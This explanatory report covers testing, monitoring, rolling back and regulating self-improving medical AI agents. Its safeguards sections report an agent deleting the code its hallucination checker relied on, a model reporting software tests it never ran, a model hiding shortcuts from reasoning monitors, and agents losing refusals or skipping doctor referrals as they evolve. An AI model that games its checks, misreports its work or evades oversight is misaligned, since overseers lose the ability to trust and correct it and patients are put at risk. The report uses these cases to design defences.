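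Delayed adoption probably helped even though the trials were small, because they could still catch the worst tools. Over 30 rounds, full MedRSI rejected 43 tools that had passed the discovery test, and 29 of them lowered accuracy on average in their trials. A cohort with eight glaucoma cases is often enough to detect a four-point drop in accuracy, but not to distinguish a half-point gain from no gain.

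### How small losses add up

Developers sometimes accept a change that makes an agent slightly less accurate because it is faster or cheaper. That can be reasonable once, but it becomes dangerous if they compare each version only with the one before, because the small losses can add up.

Suppose an agent has 90% sensitivity, and the hospital accepts a new version if its sensitivity is at most two points lower than the last version's. If ten changes in a row each lower sensitivity by one point, all ten pass, but sensitivity falls to 80% and the agent misses twice as many patients as it did at the start. If the hospital had compared each new version with the original instead, it would have rejected the third change under the same two-point limit.

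Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Each proposed version alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity by 2.5 points, while raising the other by 1.25 points, so every two changes lowered both by 1.25 points. Sensitivity fell to 71.5% under a policy that compared each proposal only with the latest version, compared with 78.8% for the unchanged model.

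Comparing proposals only with the original model has a different weakness, because an agent can lose much of its earlier gain and still beat the original. In another simulation, the original model was poor, with about 70% sensitivity, and the proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy of comparing only with the original ended at 74.9% sensitivity, while one that compared each proposal with every version approved so far ended at 79.9%.

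Even the more careful policy failed when the models' relative performance kept changing. It averaged 69% sensitivity over the run, compared with 71% for a model that never changed, and finished at 63%, compared with 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such methods control the error rate only while the data distribution stays the same, which a hospital can't rely on when its patients and equipment are changing.

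In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) propose three measures that separate the effects of changes to the agent from those of changes in the clinic's data. Learning is the model's improvement on current data, potential is the change in performance that comes from the data, and retention is how much of its earlier ability the model keeps. A hospital can estimate all three by testing two versions of the model on two sets of cases, as in this invented example.

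| Accuracy | Last year's cases, old scanner | This month's cases, new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 78% |
| New version | 84% | 88% |

The old version's score fell 12 points when the new scanner arrived. The new version scores 10 points higher than the old one on current patients but 6 points lower on last year's. If the old scanner is gone, the hospital should probably accept the change, but it shouldn't install the new version at a clinic that still uses the old kind of scanner.

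### Wearing out a test set

A locked test set becomes less informative with repeated use. Each result reveals something about the cases in it, so later changes can start to fit those patients instead of patients in general.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and made more changes in the same direction as those that had. Without a correction for repeated testing, the chance of approving at least one bad change was 75%. By the end, AUROC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 on the test set, but it had really fallen by 0.025 on average.

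The simplest remedy is to use fresh cases for every change, but this takes a lot of them. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the total number of cases, where T is the number of changes, ε is the largest acceptable error in each measurement and δ is the chance that any measurement exceeds it:

n = T × ln(2T/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

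A hospital would need about 12,000 labelled cases to measure accuracy to within five percentage points for ten changes, with 95% confidence in all ten results.

Feng and colleagues look for a more efficient way to reuse the same cases. The developer learns only whether each change passed, not its score, and their procedure divides one error budget among all the tests. Dividing it equally makes each test very strict, because the developer's next change can depend on every earlier result, and the budget must cover every test that could arise. Three changes can lead to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different tests, and 15 changes to 32,767. The improved methods pass a successful test's share of the budget on to later tests and account for how similar the versions are. In a simulation with 800 cases and up to 15 mostly helpful changes, an average of two changes passed with equal division and 5.5 with the best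 new method.

An agent could also copy the answers into its own files. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate model to check proposed changes for failed questions and their correct answers. Agents that store past cases especially need such a check, since a test patient in memory makes the agent look better than it is.

### Checking results as they arrive

Staff who watch a trial will want to stop it as soon as the new version is ahead. With an ordinary statistical test, stopping this way makes false positives more common, because each look is another chance for a random difference to appear statistically significant.

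*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) avoids the problem by using a test that works like a series of bets. The old and new versions of the agent handle the same cases, and the test ignores any case that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when only the new version is right, and shrinks by half when only the old one is. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Staff can therefore check after every patient and accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 20.

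Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ is about 26), but with one loss, the new version needs ten wins. With bets this large, the stake tends to shrink unless the new version wins at least 63% of the disagreements. Gaining or losing a fifth of the stake each time lowers this to 55%, but then the new version needs 17 wins even if it never loses. The hospital should run separate tests for patients with the disease and those without it. Otherwise, a new version could pass by correctly clearing more healthy people while missing more sick ones.

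ZayxShawn tried this on small language models that solve school mathematics problems. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any change that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were false improvements. The most fragile model lost 4.9 points. The betting test accepted almost nothing, but its guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that proposes 100 useless changes could keep as many as five on average.

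*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the share of bad changes across a whole run. On reading and programming tasks, 45.6% of the changes accepted by the usual rule brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% under the paper's method. The average final gains were similar (24.8 points against 23.6), so the main benefit was avoiding setbacks along the way. Two stricter methods together accepted three changes across all the runs. The guarantee allows a loss of almost 10 points per round against the current version, so losses could still build up over several rounds (bio-creep).

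Agents often propose several changes at once. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a whole batch of changes under one error limit. The test can require that a change improve the tasks it targets without worsening others. In one set of experiments, the method needed only 19.4% of the possible test runs to reach a decision. But the error guarantee covers a fixed set of tasks, not new patients. The method also saves computing time, but a hospital is more likely to run short of confirmed diagnoses.

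### Running a new version silently

A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the new version's results, can show whether that version works with today's patients and data feeds. Stored cases can't show this. *The silent trial* describes a trial of a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The team found differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was blocked and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of silent data.

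According to *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside hospital record systems, silent trials also catch broken data connections and mistakes in how the original test patients were selected, such as excluding patients using information that isn't available yet when the model makes its prediction. Silent trials can be fairly large. The one in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covered 1,052 admissions over six months at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital.

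*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running these trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* urges adopting international ones.

To test a change to a self-improving agent, a hospital can run a frozen copy of the new version beside the current one on the same patients. It should also run a second copy of the current version, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), an identical copy of an agent failed on 25.9% of the tasks the original had solved at every attempt. Without the second copy, the hospital might blame the new version for errors caused by random variation.

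Silent trials also have limits. Doctors still see the current version's advice, which can influence both the outcomes and the recorded diagnoses. The silent version also can't gather its own evidence. If it requests an ultrasound that nobody ordered, it gets no result, so a silent trial tests how an agent interprets findings better than it tests how the agent investigates a patient. Clinicians could review a sample of its requests, and a simulated clinic could supply the missing answers.

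### A workable acceptance test

A hospital could combine these methods as follows:

1. Freeze the candidate. Before testing begins, write down what it should improve, how many cases the test needs and what results it must achieve.
2. Screen it on stored cases, including confirmed cases of rare, dangerous diseases. Tell the agent only whether it passed.
3. Run it silently on patients who arrive after the freeze, beside the original version, the current version and a second copy of the current version.
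4. Obtain independent diagnoses for the patients whom any version flags and for a random sample of those whom every version clears.
5. Compare the versions patient by patient, with separate results for sensitivity and specificity.
6. Accept the candidate only if it passes against the original and every version approved since, and stays above the minimum set for each important group. If the result is unclear, keep the current version.

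*SAGE* (2026) also compares answers case by case, and gives extra weight to answers that a change turns from right to wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, it cut the regression rate from 36.5% to zero and raised the final score from 34.15 to 48.78. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets separate limits for benefit and damage. A hospital applying this rule would keep a change only if a cautious estimate of its benefit was large enough and a pessimistic estimate of its damage was small enough.

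The original version is a useful fixed baseline, but after a change of scanner or guideline it may perform so badly that almost any candidate looks good. The hospital therefore also needs absolute limits, such as a rule that sensitivity may never fall below 85%. It must also relabel old test cases if the definition of the disease changes. In the United States, the manufacturer may have to set such rules in advance in a predetermined change control plan.

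### How many patients the test needs

The answer depends mainly on how often the two versions disagree. Suppose they give different answers for 10% of patients with the disease, and the new version is really just as sensitive as the old one. To rule out a loss of d, the hospital needs roughly this many confirmed cases:

n = 6.2 × 0.10 ÷ d²

The factor 6.2 corresponds to a 5% chance of accepting a change that causes a loss of d and a 20% chance of rejecting one that causes no loss. Ruling out a five-point loss (d = 0.05) takes about 250 patients with the disease, and ruling out a two-point loss takes about 1,550. With 250 of these patients, the hospital also has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points. If it tested each version on a different group of patients, it would need about 450 in each group to rule out a five-point loss.

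Smaller groups need wider limits. With 50 confirmed cases from one site, the same calculation can rule out only losses larger than about 11 points. Too many limits also block good changes. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent limits, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. It makes sense to set limits only for the few groups in which harm is most likely or most serious, and to treat poor results elsewhere as a reason to investigate.

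For a rare disease, the hospital may have to rely on stored cases. If a new version misses none of 60 confirmed cases that the old one detected, the hospital can be 95% confident that it would newly miss fewer than 5% of such patients. With only 20 cases, that limit rises to 14%.

If a hospital splits a 5% error budget across ten changes, each test gets 0.5% and needs about 470 cases instead of 250. At 10 confirmed cases a week, testing the changes one after another would take nine years. If the hospital instead freezes all ten candidates on the same day and runs them silently on the same patients, the batch takes 47 weeks. Those results won't show whether the changes work together, so any combination needs its own test. An agent that rewrites itself every night will produce changes far faster than one hospital can test them, so it should save them as candidates for a few larger trials, preferably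 shared with other hospitals.

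## Keeping safeguards intact and reversing bad changes

An acceptance test can pass a change that makes an agent more accurate but also more dangerous if the test doesn't measure the behaviour that keeps patients safe, such as refusing an unsafe request, referring a hard case to a doctor or reporting that a scan is unreadable.

An agent that learns from a score that counts only its correct diagnoses will learn to stop passing hard cases to doctors. Suppose an agent sees 1,000 patients. It diagnoses 900 of them, 810 correctly, and passes the 100 hardest cases to a doctor, so it scores 81%. A new version diagnoses everyone and gets 40 of the hard cases right, so it scores 85%. But the number of patients with a wrong diagnosis has risen from 90 to 150, and no doctor knows to look at the extra 60.

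### Four kinds of change, tested separately

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents lose safeguards as they improve themselves. They separately examined changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of the agent's steps, which is part of its control code).

In the memory test, a coding agent repaired software for three rounds and wrote down lessons from the work. In the workflow test, a program searched for the sequence of steps that scored best on programming problems. The researchers then gave each agent 160 requests for malicious software. As a remedy, they told the first agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and told the second to consider safety when choosing among its answers.

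| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow made three attempts at each task and picked the best. It could favour more detailed attempts, which could be more harmful when the request was for malicious code. A programmer checking this change for signs of danger would probably have approved it, because it looked harmless.

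To test how safely agents use tools they build, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and might lead the agent to build a tool, while the second was one where careless use of that tool could do harm. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with a range of 56% to 76% across models. In a separate example, an agent built a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient.

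Models trained on tasks they had made up themselves also became less safe. The decline was gradual in models that researchers tracked through 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Learning from memory could make an agent unsafe more suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. A hospital that tests its agent once a month could miss a change like this for weeks.

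In one simulated medical case, the agent's memory held earlier cases in which reassuring the patient had gone well. When a patient reported being shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without memories, none of the models tested acted unsafely in this set of 40 cases. The test shows that misleading memories can override a model's judgement. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the test does not show how often an agent would write such memories itself.

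### Whether harmless experience is enough

Two follow-ups from 2026 seem to disagree about where the danger comes from. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories gathered only from harmless tasks, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests. On one set of browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38%, so the content of the memories caused the increase. Their explanation is that stored experience is mostly about how to finish a task, which makes the agent more inclined to act.

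Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, gave agents alternating malicious and harmless tasks, let them save reusable skills, and then gave them three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them did harm in the new session. When the earlier tasks were all harmless, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

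Zhao and colleagues measured whether an agent carries out a harmful request, while Mao and colleagues measured whether it does harm that nobody asked for, so their results are compatible. Harmless experience seems to weaken refusals, but an agent usually needs a bad example to learn a harmful procedure. In a hospital, that example might be a staff member's rushed shortcut.

Both groups also found that making agents safer can make them less useful. Stored examples of refusals made agents safer, but the agents also refused some harmless requests. Mao and colleagues propose checking each skill when the agent saves it and again when it reuses it. This cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. SecureClaw, an existing rule-based guard, cut harm nearly as much, to 4.7%, and the agents completed 60% of their tasks, so it looks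 like the better trade-off.

### An agent that disabled its own detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. In each round, an agent studies the records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one. After 80 rounds, with the underlying model unchanged, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on a test of software repair, up from 20%.

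The researchers also used the system to fix a fault in that model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect when the model invented tool results, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A checker then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would mean that the model was imitating a tool. One version of the agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with real improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

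Zhang and colleagues hid the checker from the agent and found that gaming was more frequent when it was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the checker relied on a log that the agent could edit. The archive helped by keeping a record of each change for people to read.

The agent had no control over the rules for choosing which versions to build on. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems that also let an agent edit its improvement procedure, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a later system that rewrites its tools while in use. A hospital has good reason to avoid both kinds of system.

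### What carries over to medicine

None of these experiments involved patients, but the mechanism carries over to clinical agents. They also keep memories, build tools and learn from incomplete scores, so they can lose a safeguard that the score doesn't measure. They could also interfere with a log. Suppose a hospital counts how often the agent's reported tumour size differs from its measuring tool's result. An agent that can edit the logging code could bring the count to zero by no longer recording the tool's result.

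The size of the risk is conjecture. Refusing to write malicious software is different from sending a patient with chest pain to a doctor, and a model may keep one behavior and lose the other. Most of the models in these experiments are also old now. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

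Learning can also strengthen safeguards if the training score includes them. The ResidencyRL agent, whose training penalized dangerous mistakes, became better at spotting warning signs of serious illness. But a developer has to measure safety directly because, as the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, evidence that an agent is capable is not evidence that it is safe.

### The agent's written reasoning as evidence

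Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Overseers can read this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to skip a check. Penalizing the model whenever such a plan appears can teach it to leave the plan out of its text.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

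*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. An overseer who counted only the words would have thought shortcuts had fallen by more than half when they had increased. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The percentages come from one small run that did not feed into any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

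Staff should investigate if an agent writes that it will skip a safety check, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that it will run the check. Staff should also compare what the agent writes with a log that it can't edit, since the model in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a convincing account of tests it never ran.

A self-improving agent could come under the same pressure without any change to its weights. If a hospital automatically rejects every proposed rule whose explanation mentions skipping a step, rules that skip a step without mentioning it would still pass. Over many rounds, they would make up a growing share of the unsafe rules. Nobody appears to have measured this in a clinical agent. A hospital can reduce the risk by judging proposed rules on what the agent does with them in test cases. It can still use the explanations to decide which rules to investigate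 first.

### Protections that don't depend on the agent's cooperation

The agent should be unable to edit some parts of the system, including its logs, its permissions and the rules for calling a doctor. Telling it not to edit them is not enough, as the agent that removed the markers showed. The hospital can keep these parts on a separate computer where the agent has no write access. A small program there could, for example, alert a doctor about every patient with chest pain and low blood pressure, whatever the agent concludes. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that selection for performance can eliminate safety tools. A tool that double-checks drug doses is clearly at risk, because it takes time and seldom changes an answer.

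The agent should also have no access to the evaluation or to any log the evaluation relies on. A hospital can also set traps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to programming tasks, designed so that a computer can reliably detect when an agent takes one. A clinical test might place a file of answers where the agent has no reason to look, and fail any version of the agent that opens it.

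Every change needs a version number and a record of the cases that prompted it, the older entries it drew on, and the person who approved it. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping this record in a log that nobody can alter, and testing the procedure for restoring an earlier version before anyone needs it.

They also recommend a safety test before any change goes live. Unlike an accuracy test, it doesn't have to wait for confirmed diagnoses, because staff can write emergency cases for which the right action is already known. Suppose a hospital has 300 of these cases, the agent normally calls a doctor in 99% of them, and a new version fails if it misses eight or more. A version as safe as the old one has about a 1% chance of failing, while a version that calls a doctor in only 95% of emergencies has about a 98% chance. With only 100 cases and failure set at four or more misses, the test would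 catch the less safe version about 74% of the time. The test should include routine cases too, because an agent that calls a doctor for everyone would pass the emergency part.

Limiting how often the agent changes also makes it easier to find the cause of a fault. If a fault takes ten weeks to show up in confirmed diagnoses and the agent changes every night, any of 70 changes could have caused it. If the agent changes once every two weeks, there are only about five changes to check, though each may contain several edits.

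Finally, an alarm should be able to pause the agent's learning without waiting for a person, but only a person should be able to end the pause. The alarm can be sensitive because the agent keeps working in its current form, so a false alarm only delays a little learning. Taking the agent out of use is more disruptive and needs stronger evidence, such as a failed safety test. Switching off its memory is a step in between. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that unsafe answers became substantially less common when models worked without the memory they had built up. The agent would also lose the useful lessons in its memory, so a hospital should test this mode in advance.

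### Why rollback is harder than restoring a file

Restoring an old file is easy, and *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent's whole memory to an earlier state. As with model weights, this removes good lessons along with bad ones. If an agent has written 240 notes in six weeks and 30 of them are bad, restoring its memory from before those six weeks also deletes the 210 good ones.

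Deleting only the bad notes is harder, because the agent may have built on them. Suppose it wrongly notes that a certain shadow is harmless. It might then set a tool to ignore such shadows, write a general rule based on ten cases that the tool handled, and share the rule with an agent in another department. Deleting the original note would not reset the tool or remove the rule from either agent.

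*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes tracing such effects. The method draws a graph of what depended on the faulty memory and keeps any conclusion that has independent, trusted support. It then repeats the affected steps that matter for the final answer. It keeps the faulty memory for auditing but prevents the agent from using it.

The graph can only be as complete as the records it is built from. According to *MemShift* (2026), a list of what an agent read shows only approximately what a memory depends on. For example, an agent may retrieve ten notes and rely on one. Some effects leave no entry, such as when nobody orders a biopsy because the agent dismissed a tumour.

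Software cannot undo what has already happened to patients. A doctor may have signed a report or told a patient that all is well, so the hospital has to find the affected patients and review their care.

The old version may also no longer fit the clinic. If the hospital has replaced its scanner or adopted a new guideline since the old version was in use, restoring it brings back outdated behavior. Staff should test it on current patients first, and for a while the safest fallback may be for doctors to work without the agent.

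There is little experience with reversing bad changes in AI agents. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any kind of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### A hypothetical scanner upgrade

In a hypothetical example, a hospital performs 200 low-dose chest CT scans a week, and an agent drafts the reports for radiologists to sign. The agent has correctly learned that haze on these images is usually an artefact. It has also set a tool to filter out faint haze before looking for disease.

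| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier upgrades the scanner's software, which removes most of the artefact. Nobody tells the team that runs the agent. |
| 18 | After about 500 scans, the image monitor raises an alarm. The agent automatically stops learning, and radiologists begin reading every scan before they see its draft. |
| 19 | Staff find the upgrade in the equipment log and confirm that the images have changed. |
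| 20 | They withdraw 60 memories labelled with the old scanner software and 14 later ones that drew on them. They also reset the tool. |
| 21–32 | Radiologists review the 500 scans without seeing the agent's drafts, and doctors contact the patients affected. |
| 33–38 | Staff test the repaired agent on images from the upgraded scanner and on scripted emergencies. |
| 39 | The agent resumes learning, with limits. |

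Restoring the agent's version from the day before the scanner upgrade would not have helped, because that version already contained the rule about haze. The rule was correct when the agent learned it, but staff have to withdraw it because the scanner has changed.

The radiologists start with the 40 scans where the log shows the agent used the haze rule, and they find six patients with real disease. They then check a random 100 of the other 460 and find one more. The tool had filtered out the haze on that scan before the agent could apply the rule, so the log doesn't show the rule being used. At that rate, the remaining 360 scans would contain about four more cases, so the radiologists read those scans too. Even if the sample had contained no cases, the remaining scans could have contained as many as ten. At five minutes per scan, the whole review takes about 42 hours.

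The review also produces 500 independently read scans from the upgraded scanner, which staff can use to test the repaired agent. Few of these scans show disease, so the test can reveal a large fault but not a small one. For this reason, when learning resumes, the agent may save new cases, but a radiologist must approve any new rule about images. Staff also give the image monitor a new reference period, because the new images would set off the alarm every week if compared with the old ones.

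Some of the 60 memories about the old scanner concern anatomy and are probably still right. Staff restore those that are still accurate on the new images. The withdrawn haze rule stays in the archive with the date of the upgrade, in case another site still runs the old software.

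## Getting and keeping regulatory permission for an agent that changes

In the scanner example, the hospital withdrew 74 memories, reset a tool and let its agent resume learning within six weeks. If the agent had been an authorized medical device, some of those repairs might have needed a regulator's permission first.

In the United States, a company needs FDA authorization to sell most diagnostic software, and usually needs it again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. An agent that changed every week could therefore need a new application every week. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The company lists its intended changes in the original application, and if the FDA authorizes the list, the company can make them without applying again.

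### What goes into a change control plan

The FDA's current advice on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It replaced a December 2024 version with the same title, and both call for the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
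- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

In the 2024 version, the FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker sets the pass mark in advance, keeps the test data separate from the training data, and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. The two comparisons guard against bio-creep, the build-up of small losses in performance. If a change fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

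According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 guidance covers both manual and automatic updates, whether they apply everywhere or only at one hospital. In 2024, the FDA promised only to "consider" plans for automatic updates. It suggested that makers limit how far the software may change itself and talk to the agency before applying. For local updates, the plan has to state which conditions at a site justify a change.

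The maker usually has to file a new application to make a change the plan doesn't list, to depart from the protocol, or to alter the plan itself. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity close to the original's | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
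| Skin lesion software | Use on other phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a certain disorder, at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube checker | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

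The ventilator maker needed a new application even though it had permission for the change, because it couldn't carry out the test it had promised. In the feeding tube example, the new function was as accurate as the old one, but the maker hadn't listed it.

The guidance is not binding, but it is based on binding law. If a maker departs from its plan, its device will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under that law, and the maker may not sell it across state lines. The FDA can respond with a seizure or a court injunction.

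The paperwork also suits a device that changes a few times a year better than one that changes every night. The FDA expects the labelling to describe the version in use, including site-specific changes, and the maker has to tell users about differences in performance. With nightly changes, that could mean a new performance summary every day, which doctors are unlikely to read.

### A recalibration and an invented tool

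Recalibrating an agent's risk scores fits this system well. Suppose a plan allows the maker to multiply every patient's odds of disease by one number between 0.5 and 2. A patient scored at 10% risk could then be rescored at anywhere from about 5% to 18%. FDA reviewers can work out the most extreme result before any patient is affected and decide whether to accept it.

The plan would also have to state which outcomes the maker may use, how many it needs and how often it may recalibrate. In the earlier example, the agent's warnings had saved ward patients, and learning from the record then cut their predicted risk from 40% to 20%. That change multiplies the odds by 0.375, so this plan would have blocked it. The plan must measure each change against the original version, because if the maker could halve the odds again every quarter, a predicted risk of 10% would fall below 1% within a year.

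A tool that the agent invents is much harder to list in a plan. To include MedRSI's tools for outlining and measuring the optic cup, the developers would have had to predict the weakness, the remedy and a suitable reference measurement before the agent saw its first patient.

The developers might instead ask for permission to add any tool that passes three trials. But that request wouldn't identify the changes, so the FDA couldn't link each test to a specific change, and nobody could assess how a growing set of unknown tools would work together. Even a tool that performed well in trials might give the agent a new function, as in the collapsed lung example.

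A narrower plan might cover one family of tools, such as programs that measure distances on the same kind of image, and set a maximum error relative to specialists' measurements. It's unclear whether the FDA would accept such a plan. Until it does, the safer course is to keep invented tools as candidates and include the useful ones in the next application.

The 2024 guidance mostly concerns retrained models, and a note in an agent's memory changes no weights. But a note with an instruction to ignore haze can change a diagnosis as much as retraining can. If notes count as significant changes, the plan needs to limit what they can contain, perhaps allowing notes about file formats but not about how to interpret a finding.

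### How much authorized devices may change

Plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had written them into law, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One of the earliest covered Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020 to help staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The plan let the maker, but not the software itself, choose improvements to a product whose purpose was fixed.

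Automated insulin systems come closer to self-improvement, because they adjust to each patient without anyone approving each change. The Omnipod 5, which the FDA cleared in January 2022, uses glucose sensor readings to set the insulin dose every five minutes. The system updates its estimate of the patient's insulin needs each time the patient changes the pump, normally about every three days. The iLet, cleared in May 2023, starts with only the patient's weight and adapts its dosing based on glucose readings.

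These insulin systems change numbers inside a fixed dosing method, so the FDA could review the method and its limits once. The adjustment is part of the cleared product rather than a later modification. A wrong dose also shows up in the glucose readings within hours, and a bad estimate affects only one patient. A diagnostic agent that writes a general rule, by contrast, may wait weeks for a pathology result, and the rule can affect every patient.

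One cleared device, UpDoc, involves a language model. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes UpDoc, which was cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising. MedTech Dive, however, reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may define such a device differently, since the fixed protocol governs care in UpDoc. Because that protocol is fixed, UpDoc isn't a precedent for an agent that rewrites its own rules.

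### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA asked for comments on a broader approach in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It does not change policy or set a standard of evidence for applications, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington points out that the FDA's last discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later, so formal rules for generative AI may be a long way off.

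The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow from relying on a wrong output. The four levels of independence are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Among the examples Innolitics gives, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Firm advice is still directive if the software adds "talk to your doctor".

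A conversation can become more directive as it goes on, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An agent could also become more directive across many conversations as it learns. If it learned that doctors respond faster to "start antibiotics" than to "infection is possible", it could begin to favor the first wording and move up the scale of independence without gaining any new function. The maker would have to check for this after each change.

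According to Covington, the framework doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the levels relate to the three existing classes of device.

#### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence before sale, inspired by how doctors qualify. The maker would begin with benchmark tests of up to ten abilities, chosen to suit the device. These abilities include recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's role, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing equally well for different groups of patients. For agents, the FDA adds planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and pausing for a person before doing anything irreversible.

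The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could use stored patient data, silent trials, consultations with actors, clinicians' review of real cases or full prospective studies, though not every device would need a prospective study. The maker would test the finished product as hospitals will use it, not the underlying model alone.

A test of a self-improving agent evaluates the agent only as it was on the day of the test. Periodic retesting would help, but an agent that learned from its own benchmark results could improve its score without getting better at practicing medicine.

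#### Accepting less certainty before sale

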